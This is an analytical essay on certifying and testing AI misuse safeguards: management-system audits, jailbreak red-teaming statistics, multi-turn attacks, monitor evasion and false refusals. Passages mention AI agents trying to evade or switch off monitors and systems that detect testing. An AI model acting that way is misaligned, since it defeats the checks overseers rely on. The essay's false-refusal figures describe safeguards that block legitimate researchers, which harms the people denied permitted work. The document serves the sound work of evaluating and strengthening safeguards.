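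Stage 2 covers effectiveness in the sense that the auditors must look at how the company performs against its own objectives and targets. If Fernhill's records showed that its filter blocked 96 percent of requests, and Fernhill released it despite a target of 98 percent, a competent auditor would report that. The auditor might also ask how the biologists chose the 1,000 requests. But the auditor is not required to attack the filter, and an audit team without a biologist could not grade the answers if it did.

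### What the certificate means and who holds one

A certificate would mean that an outside body had examined a sample of evidence and concluded that Fernhill's management system met the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001:2023 for the activities named in the scope. *Understanding ISO 42001* (Manimbo, 2026) says that the standard does not regulate AI outputs or mandate specific technical approaches. Manimbo's firm, Schellman, certifies AI companies, so he has no commercial reason to play down the certificate.

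The certifiers' rulebook is meant to keep customers from thinking a certificate covers more than it does. A certified company may not imply that the certifier has approved a product, and may not put the certifier's mark on a product or its packaging. Certifiers must also keep their marks off laboratory test reports. Fernhill could display the mark on a page about its governance, but printing it beside "99 percent" in its system card would encourage the misunderstanding these rules are meant to prevent. A management-system audit is also not a legal compliance audit.

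IAF and ISO had to make the same distinction for ISO 9001, the much older quality management standard. They wrote that a certified organisation "consistently provides products that meet customer and applicable statutory and regulatory requirements". Later in the same statement, they explained that ISO 9001 sets requirements for the management system, not for products, and that certification does not necessarily ensure that every product conforms. The quoted passage describes the system's purpose, but a hurried buyer could easily take it as a guarantee. In 2019, the two bodies replaced the statement with a broader one that, according to IAF's *Expected outcomes of management systems certification* (2019), also covers what an organisation should not expect from certification.

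With ISO 9001, a customer's specification at least defines a good product. Certification Working Group's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), based on two years of discussions among academics, auditors and companies, criticised early AI management standards for covering how organisations make decisions but not what they should aim for, whether safety, efficiency or profit. It called for governments to set those aims. Until they do, developers can conform whether they tolerate a high risk of misuse or very little, as long as they have a reasoned policy and follow it.

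Most of the best-known developers now have a certificate. CEPA lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM, and notes that large technology companies have obtained it for parts of their AI operations. The scopes differ:

- IBM's certificate covers the management system for one family of language models, Granite, according to Gauthier and Leist, in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*.
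- OpenAI's *Security & privacy* describes a management system that covers the company's consumer and business products and models, in its role as an AI producer and provider. This is broad, but the wording does not settle whether it reaches unreleased models that staff use internally.
- Anthropic (2025) announced a certificate for "our AI management system" from Schellman, which the American accreditation board ANAB has accredited, and said that the certificate itself was available on its Trust Center, the company's website for security and compliance information.

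Anthropic called the certificate "independent validation" that it had a comprehensive framework to identify, assess and mitigate risks. It listed rigorous testing to verify that systems behave as intended as one element of the framework. A certifier can confirm that such testing takes place, but whether the systems behave as intended is a separate claim. A reader who skims the announcement may not notice the difference.

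Many leading developers are certified, so the certificate does little to help a hospital choose between OpenAI and Anthropic, which both have one. The hospital could learn more from the scope statements, which certifiers must disclose on request along with the certificate's status, except in unusual cases such as a security concern. Nearly everything else from the audit is confidential unless the client agrees to release it, including the nonconformities, which are the problems the auditors found. The hospital would learn far more from those than from the fact that a developer eventually passed.

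### Two distinctions from accounting

Accountants, who have had to say precisely what they checked for much longer than AI auditors have, distinguish between the design of a control and its operation. For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm uses criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants to examine how a service company protects systems and data. A Type 1 report gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also gives an opinion on whether they operated effectively over a period, often six or twelve months.

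Suppose Fernhill requires a second engineer to approve every change to the filter. For a Type 1 report, the accountant checks that the rule makes sense and that Fernhill has put it in place. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also picks changes from across the period the report covers and looks for the second engineer's approval on each. The report describes these tests and their results, so a customer can see, for instance, that two of the 25 changes tested had no approval. This is an improvement on a certificate that shows only a pass, although companies normally share SOC 2 reports only with customers who agree to keep them confidential.

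"Operating effectively" describes the control, and the second engineer may have approved all 25 changes, including a bad filter. The examination also covers subjects other than misuse. OpenAI has had a Type 2 examination for security, availability, confidentiality and privacy, four of the five categories in the SOC 2 criteria. A chatbot that told a customer how to grow a pathogen would not breach a confidentiality control if it kept the conversation private. The fifth category, processing integrity, covers whether a system processes data completely and accurately. It is the closest of the five to a model's output, but it too has little to do with misuse.

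OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) shows clearly which of eight enterprise products are in scope for SOC 2 Type 2 and two ISO standards for security and privacy. Six are in scope for all three, while ChatGPT Business and OpenAI Presence are in scope for two. The list does not include the personal versions of ChatGPT. It also has no column for ISO/IEC 42001, though a product-by-product list would be just as useful for that standard.

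The other distinction is how much work supports the conclusion. Under the international standard for assurance work other than audits of past accounts, an accountant can give reasonable or limited assurance. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, and the accountant states a positive conclusion that, in their opinion, the statement is correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, the accountant does less work, mostly asking questions and comparing figures, and reports that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the statement is wrong. A reader can easily mistake this for the positive conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose a comparable scale of four AI Assurance Levels for AI audits.

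An assurance level measures confidence in a statement, whatever the statement is about. Reasonable assurance that Fernhill follows its testing policy is strong process evidence, but it doesn't directly show how well the safeguards hold up against attackers. Accountants can, however, give assurance on almost any statement for which there are suitable criteria. Fernhill's claim that at most 1 in 1,000 attempts gets a complete answer qualifies because it defines an attempt, an attacker and a complete answer. To give reasonable assurance on that claim, the accountant would have to bring in biologists and either repeat the attack test or supervise it closely. This would produce evidence of effectiveness, but it would cost much more than checking approvals.

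### Whether certified firms do better

The best evidence on what process certificates achieve comes from standards old enough for researchers to follow the firms that adopted them. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared companies that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not, using a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business afterwards. Among the survivors, adopters had faster growth in sales, employment, payroll and average earnings. Their injury rates fell slightly, but total injury costs did not.

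This is a weak result for worker safety. ISO 9001 is about satisfying customers, so any effect on injuries is a side effect, and a standard aimed at AI risk might do more to reduce that risk. However, injuries can fall while their total cost stays the same if the injuries prevented are mostly low-cost ones. The published totals do not show whether this happened in California, but if it did, that would be a reason to doubt that orderly management prevents rare and very costly accidents.

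The evidence on ISO 14001, the environmental standard, is more encouraging. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), the political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash examined more than 3,000 American facilities that the Clean Air Act regulates as major sources of pollution. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. The result held after they controlled for each facility's earlier emissions and compliance record, and tried to correct for the possibility that cleaner facilities were more likely to seek certification. ISO 14001 sets no emission limits, so the improvement did not come from facilities meeting a limit in the standard. The "weak swords" in the title refer to the standard's limited means of monitoring and punishing members.

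However, all of these facilities were also under federal regulation, so the study shows what a certificate added to enforceable law. Frontier developers in most countries face much less enforceable law. Emissions are also continuous and measurable, so a plant manager who sets up a management system can see within a year whether it is working, and adjust it. Fernhill gets no such feedback about attacks it failed to notice.

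Correcting for which firms choose to apply matters more to a regulator than to a buyer. If careful firms tend to seek certificates, the hospital can learn something about Fernhill from its certificate even if the audit changed nothing there. A regulator who makes the certificate compulsory loses that signal, because careless firms will get one too, and is left with only the improvement that the process itself produces. The evidence from California and the Clean Air Act facilities suggests that this improvement can be real but varies with the standard and the outcome.

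### Three failures that certificates did not prevent

Averages do not show rare disasters. In three well-known cases, a valid certificate of some kind failed to protect people, each time for a different reason. These cases are well known because they ended badly, so they cannot show how often certificates fail.

**Breast implants.** Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Hundreds of thousands of women received them before French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. EU law required an approved private body to assess the company's quality system, and the German certifier TÜV Rheinland had done so for years. It visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It did not inspect the business records or have the implants examined. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told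 police that his staff hid the evidence before the auditors came.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that checking the delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the wrong silicone. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on the underlying law in 2017, in case C-219/15. It held that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or check business records, but that they had to take all the steps necessary to meet their obligations if they had evidence that a device might not comply. The Court added that the certifier's role was to protect patients, and left the conditions for damages to national law. Schmitt lost in Germany, but in 2021 a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in a case that other patients had brought.

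The ruling interpreted a law on medical devices and does not directly apply to a voluntary AI certificate, but the facts of the case are more relevant. Like PIP, Fernhill agrees audit dates in advance and chooses much of what it shows, so it could prepare a clean set of test records for the visit if it wanted to deceive the auditors. The EU responded to PIP with a regulation that requires unannounced audits at least once every five years, with tests on product samples. Lawmakers thus kept the quality-system audit and added some evidence of effectiveness. The PIP case does not show how well an audit works on an honest company that has overlooked something, which may be the more common situation at AI developers.

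On 11 September 2012 a fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi killed more than 250 people, many of them trapped behind barred windows and locked exits. A few weeks earlier, the Italian certifier RINA had relied on a local subcontractor's audit to certify the factory to SA8000, a standard for working conditions that includes health and safety. RINA has denied responsibility. In 2020 a Pakistani court convicted two men of starting the fire deliberately, but arson does not explain why the workers could not get out.

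In this case the standard covered the hazard. SA8000 requires a safe workplace, and someone walking through the building could have tried the doors. The weakness was in the audit, and a buyer in Europe who saw only the certificate could not judge how good the audit was. Buyers who rely on an AI certificate face the same problem, and it is probably worse for them because a missing safeguard in software is harder to see than a locked door. ISO/IEC 42006 addresses this by setting requirements for certifiers. How well certifiers follow those requirements in frontier AI will become clear only when someone else repeats their audits.

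**Encrypted USB drives.** In early 2010 several manufacturers, including Kingston, SanDisk and Verbatim, warned customers of a security flaw in some of their encrypted USB drives. A German security company had found that it could read the data without the password, even though the drives' encryption modules had passed validation under FIPS 140-2, a US government standard for cryptography. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs the validation scheme with its Canadian counterpart, said that the fault appeared to lie in the software that authorised decryption, not in the validated module.

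This failure occurred because the laboratory tested one component and customers relied on the whole drive. Paperwork had not replaced testing, since FIPS validation is a technical test of a product. Similarly, an outside laboratory could confirm that Fernhill's filter blocks 99 percent of harmful requests while another route into the model, such as a service for large customers, bypasses the filter. An effectiveness test therefore also needs a scope statement, and a buyer has to compare that statement with the product being sold.

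### The same dispute in software safety

Engineers who certify software in aircraft and medical equipment have argued for decades about how much a good process proves. Aviation authorities want the probability of a catastrophic failure to be no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. Showing this at 95 percent confidence through testing alone would take about 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, which is more than 300,000 years on one machine. Certifiers could not require that, so their standards came to rely heavily on how developers work. For example, the aviation standard DO-178B sets more objectives for planning, reviewing and testing software when a failure would have worse consequences.

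In 2007 a committee of the US National Research Council challenged this approach in *Software for Dependable Systems: Sufficient Evidence?*. The committee concluded that a good process is necessary but does not show that the resulting software is dependable, so it asked for direct evidence. It wanted developers to state explicitly which properties the system must have and under what assumptions about its surroundings, and then make a case that the system has them. Since testing is rarely enough, the case should combine tests with analysis of the software, such as mathematical proof that a program cannot enter a dangerous state. The committee let developers choose their methods, provided that the evidence was good enough and that people with the right expertise had produced it.

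The committee pointed out that any such case still depends on process at some points, for example to show that the software in use is the software the engineers analysed and tested. Both sides want disciplined development, but they disagree about whether a certifier needs to examine anything more.

Fernhill can follow only part of the committee's advice. The analysis half works on ordinary code because an engineer can read it and reason about every path through it, which nobody can yet do for a large language model. *AI Certification*, by Fresz, Brajovic and Huber, summarises two German studies, one consisting of 15 interviews with experts on certification and on methods for explaining AI decisions. The experts thought that such methods could reveal errors such as bias but could not show whether a model was safe to use. Some placed more hope in formal verification, which gives mathematical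 guarantees about a system's properties. The overall conclusion was that AI certification will mainly rely on analysing the processes that produce AI systems.

That is a forecast from a small group, and the industrial partners in the other study came from car making, finance and food manufacturing. The forecast also treats the AI system as one object. Much of what protects the public from Fernhill's model is ordinary software, such as the code that closes an account after ten blocked conversations, the rule that sends every request through the filter, and the network settings around a test environment. Engineers can analyse this software in the way the committee wanted, so Fernhill has little excuse for offering only a certificate for it, even if nobody can give a proof about the model.

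Practitioners in the German studies, who are subject to process rules, also asked for clearly defined performance thresholds, which a management standard leaves the company to set.

### The case for certifying a process

The best argument for process certification is that catastrophes are rare. Suppose a careful developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and a careless one has a 1 in 100 chance. Over ten years, the careful developer has a 99 percent chance of a clean record and the careless one has a 90 percent chance. A clean decade is only 1.1 times as likely from the careful developer, so it is slightly weaker evidence than the hospital's invented certificate, which had a ratio of 1.2. Outcomes therefore reveal little about which developer is careful until after the harm. An auditor can find out this year whether Fernhill investigates near misses, whether anyone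 may stop a launch, and whether that person has ever done so.

The same rarity makes it hard to show that the process works. Levine and Toffel could count injuries, but nobody can count averted catastrophes at certified developers. Supporters can point to safety-critical software, where Certification Working Group claims that standards have a long history of good outcomes from structured risk assessment, even when the problems may be "unknown unknowns", though it gives no figures. Researchers could make some progress by studying more common events, such as how often outside experts defeat a developer's filter, or how long the developer takes to fix a reported weakness. If certified developers did no better on these measures, rarity would be a much weaker explanation for the lack of evidence that certification works.

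Fixed tests also become less reliable over time, a problem that a management system is supposed to solve. After a while, engineers learn to block Fernhill's 1,000 test requests specifically, and attackers move on to tricks that aren't on the list, so the score may rise while protection falls. A management system can require staff to collect new attacks, add them to the test and reconsider the pass mark, and an auditor can check when they did so. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, an AI video company that uses such standards, told CEPA that rigid rules struggle to keep pace with the technology, whereas standards gave his firm structure for managing risk.

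This argument works against a fixed list of prompts but much less well against testing in general, because a regulator can require a new attack by people the developer has not met. Companies can also game a process audit, as PIP did. A management system is better than testing at directing attention to hazards for which no test exists yet, provided that someone at Fernhill is looking for them and has the authority to act on what they find.

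Product tests also miss some risks entirely. Brundage and colleagues warn against judging a company from one component in isolation, because risk also comes from computing hardware, information security and the way a company makes decisions. A model can do harm without going on sale. If thieves copy Fernhill's model, they can run it without the filter, and the filter's 99 percent will be irrelevant. Auditors can address that risk by checking who has access to the model files and whether Fernhill removes access when people leave. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to verify a company's claims about its systems, and they worry that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise".

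Finally, test results are only as trustworthy as the process that produced them, and the value of evidence about that process can be roughly estimated. In the earlier example, 90 percent of sound safeguards and 10 percent of unsound ones pass the test, so a pass raised the hospital's confidence from 50 to 90 percent. Suppose that Fernhill keeps poor records, and there is a 30 percent chance that its engineers tested a different version from the one they released. If they did, a reported pass and a reported fail are equally likely, whether or not the released filter is sound. A sound filter is then reported as passing 78 percent of the time and an unsound one 22 percent of the time, so a pass should raise the hospital's confidence to only 78 percent.

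If an audit of Fernhill's records gave the hospital good reason to put the chance of a mix-up at 5 percent, the same pass would support 88 percent confidence. The audit would have restored most of the confidence lost to the poor records, even though it provided no direct evidence about the filter. Without a test result, it would have been of very little use. This benefit depends on the auditors having sampled the records that connect test results to released versions, and a general ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not show whether they did. Fernhill could ask its certifier to check those records specifically and let customers read the finding.

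## Testing whether a safeguard holds

An audit of Fernhill's records can confirm that its engineers tested version 7 of the filter, but someone still has to attack the filter to find out whether it works. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, divides the evaluation of safeguards into five steps. The developer states what its safeguards must achieve, describes them, gathers evidence that they work, plans how to reassess them, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. The steps were written for safeguards against misuse and do not cover the theft of a model.

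### Requirement and safeguards

Usage policies usually set rules for customers, such as a ban on cyberattacks. A customer who breaks such a rule has not shown that a safeguard failed, because the rule does not require safeguards to stop them. The Institute therefore asks developers to turn each rule into a requirement that safeguards prevent the banned activity, and to specify the attackers and assumptions they have in mind. Fernhill's claim that at most 1 in 1,000 attempts gets a complete answer already takes this form and includes a numerical limit, which the Institute's example lacks.

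Fernhill then lists its safeguards. The Institute distinguishes system safeguards, which stop someone with an account from getting harmful answers, from access safeguards, which keep dangerous people out altogether. Fernhill's filter is a system safeguard, and its account closures are an access safeguard. Maintenance safeguards keep both kinds effective as attackers learn. If Fernhill has none to list, a reader knows before any test that nothing prepares the filter for new attacks.

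*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) applies the five steps to an imaginary developer. The developer trains its model to refuse harmful requests, checks customers' identities, filters questions and answers, bans suspicious users, pays for reports of weaknesses, and retrains its filters every 24 hours on the attacks it has found. Testing all of these safeguards at once is awkward because testers who keep getting banned spend time opening new accounts instead of attacking the filters.

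The example therefore splits the test in two. In the main part, testers keep their accounts but are told when they would have been banned, and each of these bans adds time to their score. A separate team works out how much time to add by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. Fernhill badly needs this second team because closing an account does little if a banned attacker can open a new one.

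### What 3,000 clean attempts show

Suppose Fernhill improves the filter and hires 30 biologists, who make 100 attempts each, and none of the 3,000 attempts gets a complete answer. If the attempts were independent, this result would be just enough to support Fernhill's claim, because the 95 percent upper bound on the success rate after *n* attempts without a complete answer is about 3/*n*, which here is 0.1 percent.

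But the attempts aren't independent. A biologist who misunderstands how the filter works will probably make the same mistake in all 100 attempts. The correction for this is called the design effect, and it works as it did for prompts written from templates. With 100 attempts per tester and a correlation of 0.1 between attempts by the same tester, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.1, or 10.9. The 3,000 attempts are then equivalent to about 275 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to about 1.1 percent, eleven times the level in the claim.

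The correction is especially rough for rare events. A beta-binomial model, which gives each tester their own success rate, yields a bound closer to 0.4 percent from the same figures, which would not support the claim either. Fernhill also can't estimate the correlation from this test, because there were no failures to show whether they cluster by tester. To estimate it, Fernhill would need results from an earlier version of the filter that failed more often.

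The table applies the design effect to other ways of spending the testing budget, again with a correlation of 0.1 and no failures.

| Testers | Attempts each | Total attempts | Effective attempts | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 275 | 1.1% |
| 30 | 1,000 | 30,000 | 297 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 10 | 3,000 | 1,579 | 0.19% |
| 300 | 100 | 30,000 | 2,752 | 0.11% |

Ten times as many attempts by the same 30 people would barely lower the bound, while spreading the original 3,000 attempts across 300 people would cut it by more than four fifths.

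### Attackers who learn

Real attackers learn from each refusal, so their attempts aren't independent. Once a method works, they can use it again, and other people can copy it. Testers use the term "universal jailbreak" for a method that gets past the safeguards on nearly any harmful request.

The same average success rate can therefore reflect very different dangers. If every attempt has an independent 0.1 percent chance of success, 39 percent of attackers with 500 attempts get at least one complete answer, but practically nobody gets answers to all twelve of the weapon-making steps in Fernhill's claim. If instead one attacker in 1,000 finds a universal jailbreak and gets answers to all twelve steps, while the rest get nothing, the average is still 0.1 percent.

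Cisco tested 15 commercial models to measure how much adapting helps an attacker. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), Cisco's researchers sent roughly 30,000 single prompts and held more than 1,400 conversations in which the attacker kept going after a refusal. Attacks succeeded more often in the conversations. The success rate rose from a few percent to nearly 25 percent against OpenAI's GPT-5.4, from about 18 to 73 percent against Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and from a few percent to between 11 and 16 percent against Anthropic's models.

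Amazon's Nova models showed the opposite pattern. Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single prompts but had the lowest rate in conversations, about 8 percent. A buyer therefore can't estimate a model's conversation score by multiplying its single-prompt score by a standard factor, so the test has to include conversations.

Clymer and colleagues measure the effort needed to evade safeguards instead of counting failures. Each tester works through a set of harmful requests in any order, and the developer plots how many the tester has gotten the model to fulfill against the hours spent evading safeguards. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model would give without safeguards). If a tester finds a universal jailbreak, the curve stays flat for a while and then climbs steeply, a pattern that a single success rate would not show.

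### What testers have found

Anthropic ran the best-known early trials of a filter like Fernhill's. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are models that screen questions and answers against written rules about what to allow. Sharma and colleagues (2025) reported that testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype, for rewards of up to $15,000, and that nobody found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype refused too many harmless questions to be usable. Anthropic built a lighter version, which cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written attacks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent, and in February 2025 put it online for a week as a public challenge. In that challenge, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking it, and four passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

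The 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak were thus evidence about a filter that Anthropic could not have sold. The lighter filter may have been weaker, or the public may have included better attackers than the invited testers, and the two trials can't separate these explanations. A successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, followed in January 2026. Anthropic reported more than 1,700 hours of attacks on it without a universal jailbreak, which is a good result, but the company ran the trial itself.

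The AI Security Institute is independent of the developers, and its testers have beaten the safeguards on every system they have tried. In December 2025 it reported that the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak had grown from minutes to several hours over successive models, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that in 2026 the Institute's red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's latest ChatGPT model.

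Those times are from specialists who have their own attack software and get better with practice, so the rise from minutes to hours probably understates how much the safeguards improved. Someone with a biology degree and no experience of attacking chatbots might need far longer than six hours, but in Fernhill's threat model that person has three months, and with a published method they would need almost no time.

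A low attack success rate is consistent with the Institute's record. In a public contest covered in Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, attackers made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. About 3.4 percent of the attempts succeeded, producing over 62,000 harmful behaviours, and all 22 models proved vulnerable.

FAR.AI, an AI security research nonprofit, has compared developers under identical conditions. It combined more than 60 published techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones on each of four models, and counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on over three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a press release, reports 448 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding one cost roughly $58 on Grok and $278 on Gemini. The search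 found none on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which puts the cost of finding one on those models above $14,200.

The clean results are evidence that the safeguard holds because the same attacks broke two other models. Kaur found that developers' reports lacked this kind of comparison. By the 3/n rule, 1,500 attacks with no successes would put the share that work below 0.2 percent, but these attacks draw on the same set of about 60 techniques, so they provide less evidence than 1,500 independent attacks would. The choice of attacks also matters. On Grok, the 500 expert-guided attacks produced 385 universal jailbreaks, while the 1,000 random ones produced only 63.

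The bound also doesn't cover unpublished attacks. МирТесен's *Британский институт безопасности выявил серьёзные уязвимости в модели OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol*, a short Russian repost without figures, reports that the Institute found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol, including some that let the model exploit vulnerabilities in other people's software. If that account is right, FAR.AI's search and the Institute's team reached opposite results on the same model, and an outsider who saw only the leaderboard would have overestimated the model's safeguards.

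### Harmless questions and unreliable graders

A filter that blocked every question would pass all of these tests. Evaluators therefore also measure false refusals, the harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. Anthropic's lighter 2025 filter refused an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary traffic, and the company put the figure for the filter's 2026 successor at 0.05 percent.

An overall false-refusal rate of 0.05 percent can mean a much higher rate for some customers. If Fernhill handles 10 million conversations a day, it blocks 5,000 harmless ones. If ten of the 10 million are real attacks and the filter stops them all, only about one blocked conversation in 500 comes from an attacker. The 5,000 harmless conversations will come mostly from people who discuss microbiology. If those customers hold 50,000 conversations a day, about one in ten gets blocked, and a vaccine researcher would reach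 Fernhill's limit of ten blocks, and lose the account, after about 100 conversations. Fernhill should publish the false-refusal rate for biologists alongside the overall one.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of how likely a model is to cause or contribute to harm, and how severely, not of what the model can do. Anthropic concedes that "safer than its predecessor" means only that a model scored better on tests that someone built.

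Much of the advice is about what to measure. A model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a refusal test but fail the people who most need help, so the company wants developers to measure both harmful compliance and needless refusal. It also wants them to judge whole conversations. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a method in which one AI model plays the user and adapts to the replies, and the tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate reply at any point. In Fernhill's claim, a conversation already counts as one attempt, so this rule suits it well.

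Simulated users are cheap to run, but a thousand conversations with one simulator resemble a thousand attempts by one tester. If the correlation between conversations were 0.1, they would provide no more information than ten independent attempts, however many Fernhill ran. Using different simulators would help, as would adding some human attackers.

Anthropic also distinguishes tests that observe a model's behaviour from tests that show whether an intervention changed it. Fernhill's 3,000 attempts are only the first kind. If the same biologists would have failed to get a complete answer with the filter off, because the model knew too little or they asked badly, their failure with it on is not evidence that the filter works. Fernhill should repeat some attempts with the filter off, in a closed environment. Anthropic learned the need for a closed environment from its own incidents, after which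 it stopped many tests that gave models internet access.

*Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* (Ryan) lists the company's three priorities as defining the measurement before testing, checking AI graders against human experts, and reporting uncertainty. An AI grader can mark an answer as safe because it contains a warning, even if it then gives the instructions. If Fernhill's grader catches only 80 percent of complete answers, the bound for 3,000 clean and independent attempts rises to 3/(0.8 × 3,000), or 0.125 percent, and the claim fails for that reason alone.

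These rules are sensible, and most would be familiar to anyone who has designed a medical trial. But they leave out the attacker's effort, so a developer could follow all of them and still not know whether a skilled person needs six hours or six weeks to defeat the filter.

### Watching the safeguard in use

Every test so far relies on requests that someone made up. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make results informative beyond the settings tested. Monitoring in use avoids this problem because the requests are real. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that nobody can put a model in every situation it might meet, so the company combines fixed tests, observation of models at work, and AI agents that try to provoke bad behaviour.

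A monitor can count only the failures it detects. If Fernhill's monitor flags no successful attacks in a month, perhaps there were none, or the trick that got past the filter also got past the monitor. Fernhill can estimate how much the monitor misses by having staff send disguised attacks through ordinary accounts. If the monitor catches 45 of 50 planted attacks, or 90%, and also catches nine real ones, there were probably about ten real attacks. The estimate is too low if real attackers hide better than the staff do. OpenAI has tested its monitors in a similar way, on recorded and simulated incidents in which AI agents tried to evade them or switch them off.

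False alarms are the other difficulty. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes the monitoring of a school AI product that handles millions of messages a month. At first, only 0.6 percent of flags were correct, so analysts spent nearly all their time on harmless messages. The company loosened its grading criteria, chose a different AI grader for some tasks, and ran each grader several times, raising a flag only if every run agreed. The share of correct flags rose to 49 percent, and the 21 monitors still caught every egregious failure in a test set the team had written.

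That is a large improvement, but the test set contained only the worst failures. Requiring all the runs to agree makes subtle failures easier to miss. If a single run would catch a subtle failure 80 percent of the time, three independent runs would all catch it only 51 percent of the time. A monitor for biological weapons would also need a test set of subtle failures, since attackers will disguise their requests.

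Anthropic has tried another kind of monitor, in which Claude reviews its own conversation for misuse right after replying. *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* (O'Shei, 2026) reports the company's claim, made without figures, that since June 2026 this has caught misuse that its separate classifiers missed. O'Shei objects that a prompt that got the model to help may also get it to approve its own answer. Fernhill could test for this by checking whether self-review and the separate filter tend to miss the same attacks. If they do, combining them gives much less protection than their individual scores suggest.

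Monitoring also detects a failure only after it has happened. This is tolerable if one answer brings a user only slightly closer to a weapon and Fernhill can close the account in time, but much less so if the first successful attempt is enough to cause the harm.

### What engineers can prove

In formal verification, engineers write down a property in mathematical form and prove that a program has it for every possible input, rather than testing a sample. Amazon Web Services, for example, uses automated reasoning to check customers' access policies, which can determine whether any outsider could read a given set of files. Fernhill could use similar methods on its ordinary code to prove that no request bypasses the filter and that a closed account cannot start another conversation.

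Testing could not establish either property with that certainty, however many attempts found no failure. The proof would not cover an attacker who opens a second account, unless Fernhill had included that case in the property. It would also hold only if the servers run the code the engineers analysed. Most importantly, it would not show whether the filter recognises dangerous questions.

Researchers have proved properties of neural networks, but only of small ones. Katz and colleagues (2017) did so for experimental aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 artificial neurons each, whereas a large language model has billions of parameters. A bigger obstacle than size may be defining what to prove. An engineer can state in numbers when two aircraft are too close, but nobody has a mathematical definition of what counts as helping someone build a biological weapon.

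Some researchers still want to base AI safety on proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers build a world model, a specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and the specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier then proves that the system will stay within the specification, or at least puts a bound on the probability that it will. Such a guarantee would cover situations no tester thought of, and it would hold whether or not the system could detect that it was being tested. A simple program can check a proof even if an untrusted AI wrote it, so AI systems could do much of the work.

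Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objected that such a guarantee is about the world model, and that nobody has a model of biology or human society precise enough for the threats people worry about most. Supporters can answer that a bound relative to an imperfect model is better than no bound, and that engineers already have good models of narrower systems such as power grids. That answer is reasonable for a grid controller, but the objection is decisive for Fernhill's model at present, because the world model would have to include what a person does in a laboratory after the conversation ends. Fernhill can get some of the benefit now by proving that its access rules hold and testing the rest.

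### How soon to test again

More people attack a product after its release than before, and they share what they find, so the Institute's fourth step is a plan for regular reassessment. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the red team keeps working for as long as the model is on sale and may use any method that circulates online or that an attacker could buy. The developer promises to repair the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit.

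Clymer and colleagues checked the one-month period with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly made all the safeguards useless. Attackers already at work made faster progress, and with the paper's example figures the risk took three months to cross the limit. The margin exists because a novice with a universal jailbreak still needs weeks or months to cause large-scale harm. The researchers say their method doesn't yet handle threats that develop faster.

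Cyberattacks may now be one of those threats. In December 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off, had broken through a simulated company network in just over five hours (*OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, The Jakarta Post, 2026). The Institute had spent five months building the network, and the model solved it the first time the testers used it. The network had no human defenders, so a real company might take longer to break into. But if a universal jailbreak gave criminals that ability, repairing the filter within a month would be too late for the first victims. A developer would need to detect the jailbreak and cut off access within hours, or keep such abilities from customers whose identity it had not checked.

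### Turning effort into risk

In the Institute's last step, the developer explains why all this evidence is enough. Developers often skip this step. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticises OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for publishing strong-looking results on what their models can do in biology without explaining why those results indicate safety. *Declare and Justify* (2024) extends Kelly's demand for stated and justified assumptions to AI evaluations.

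The explanation in Clymer and colleagues' example is a calculation they call an uplift model, which estimates how much harm the AI system adds. The annual risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

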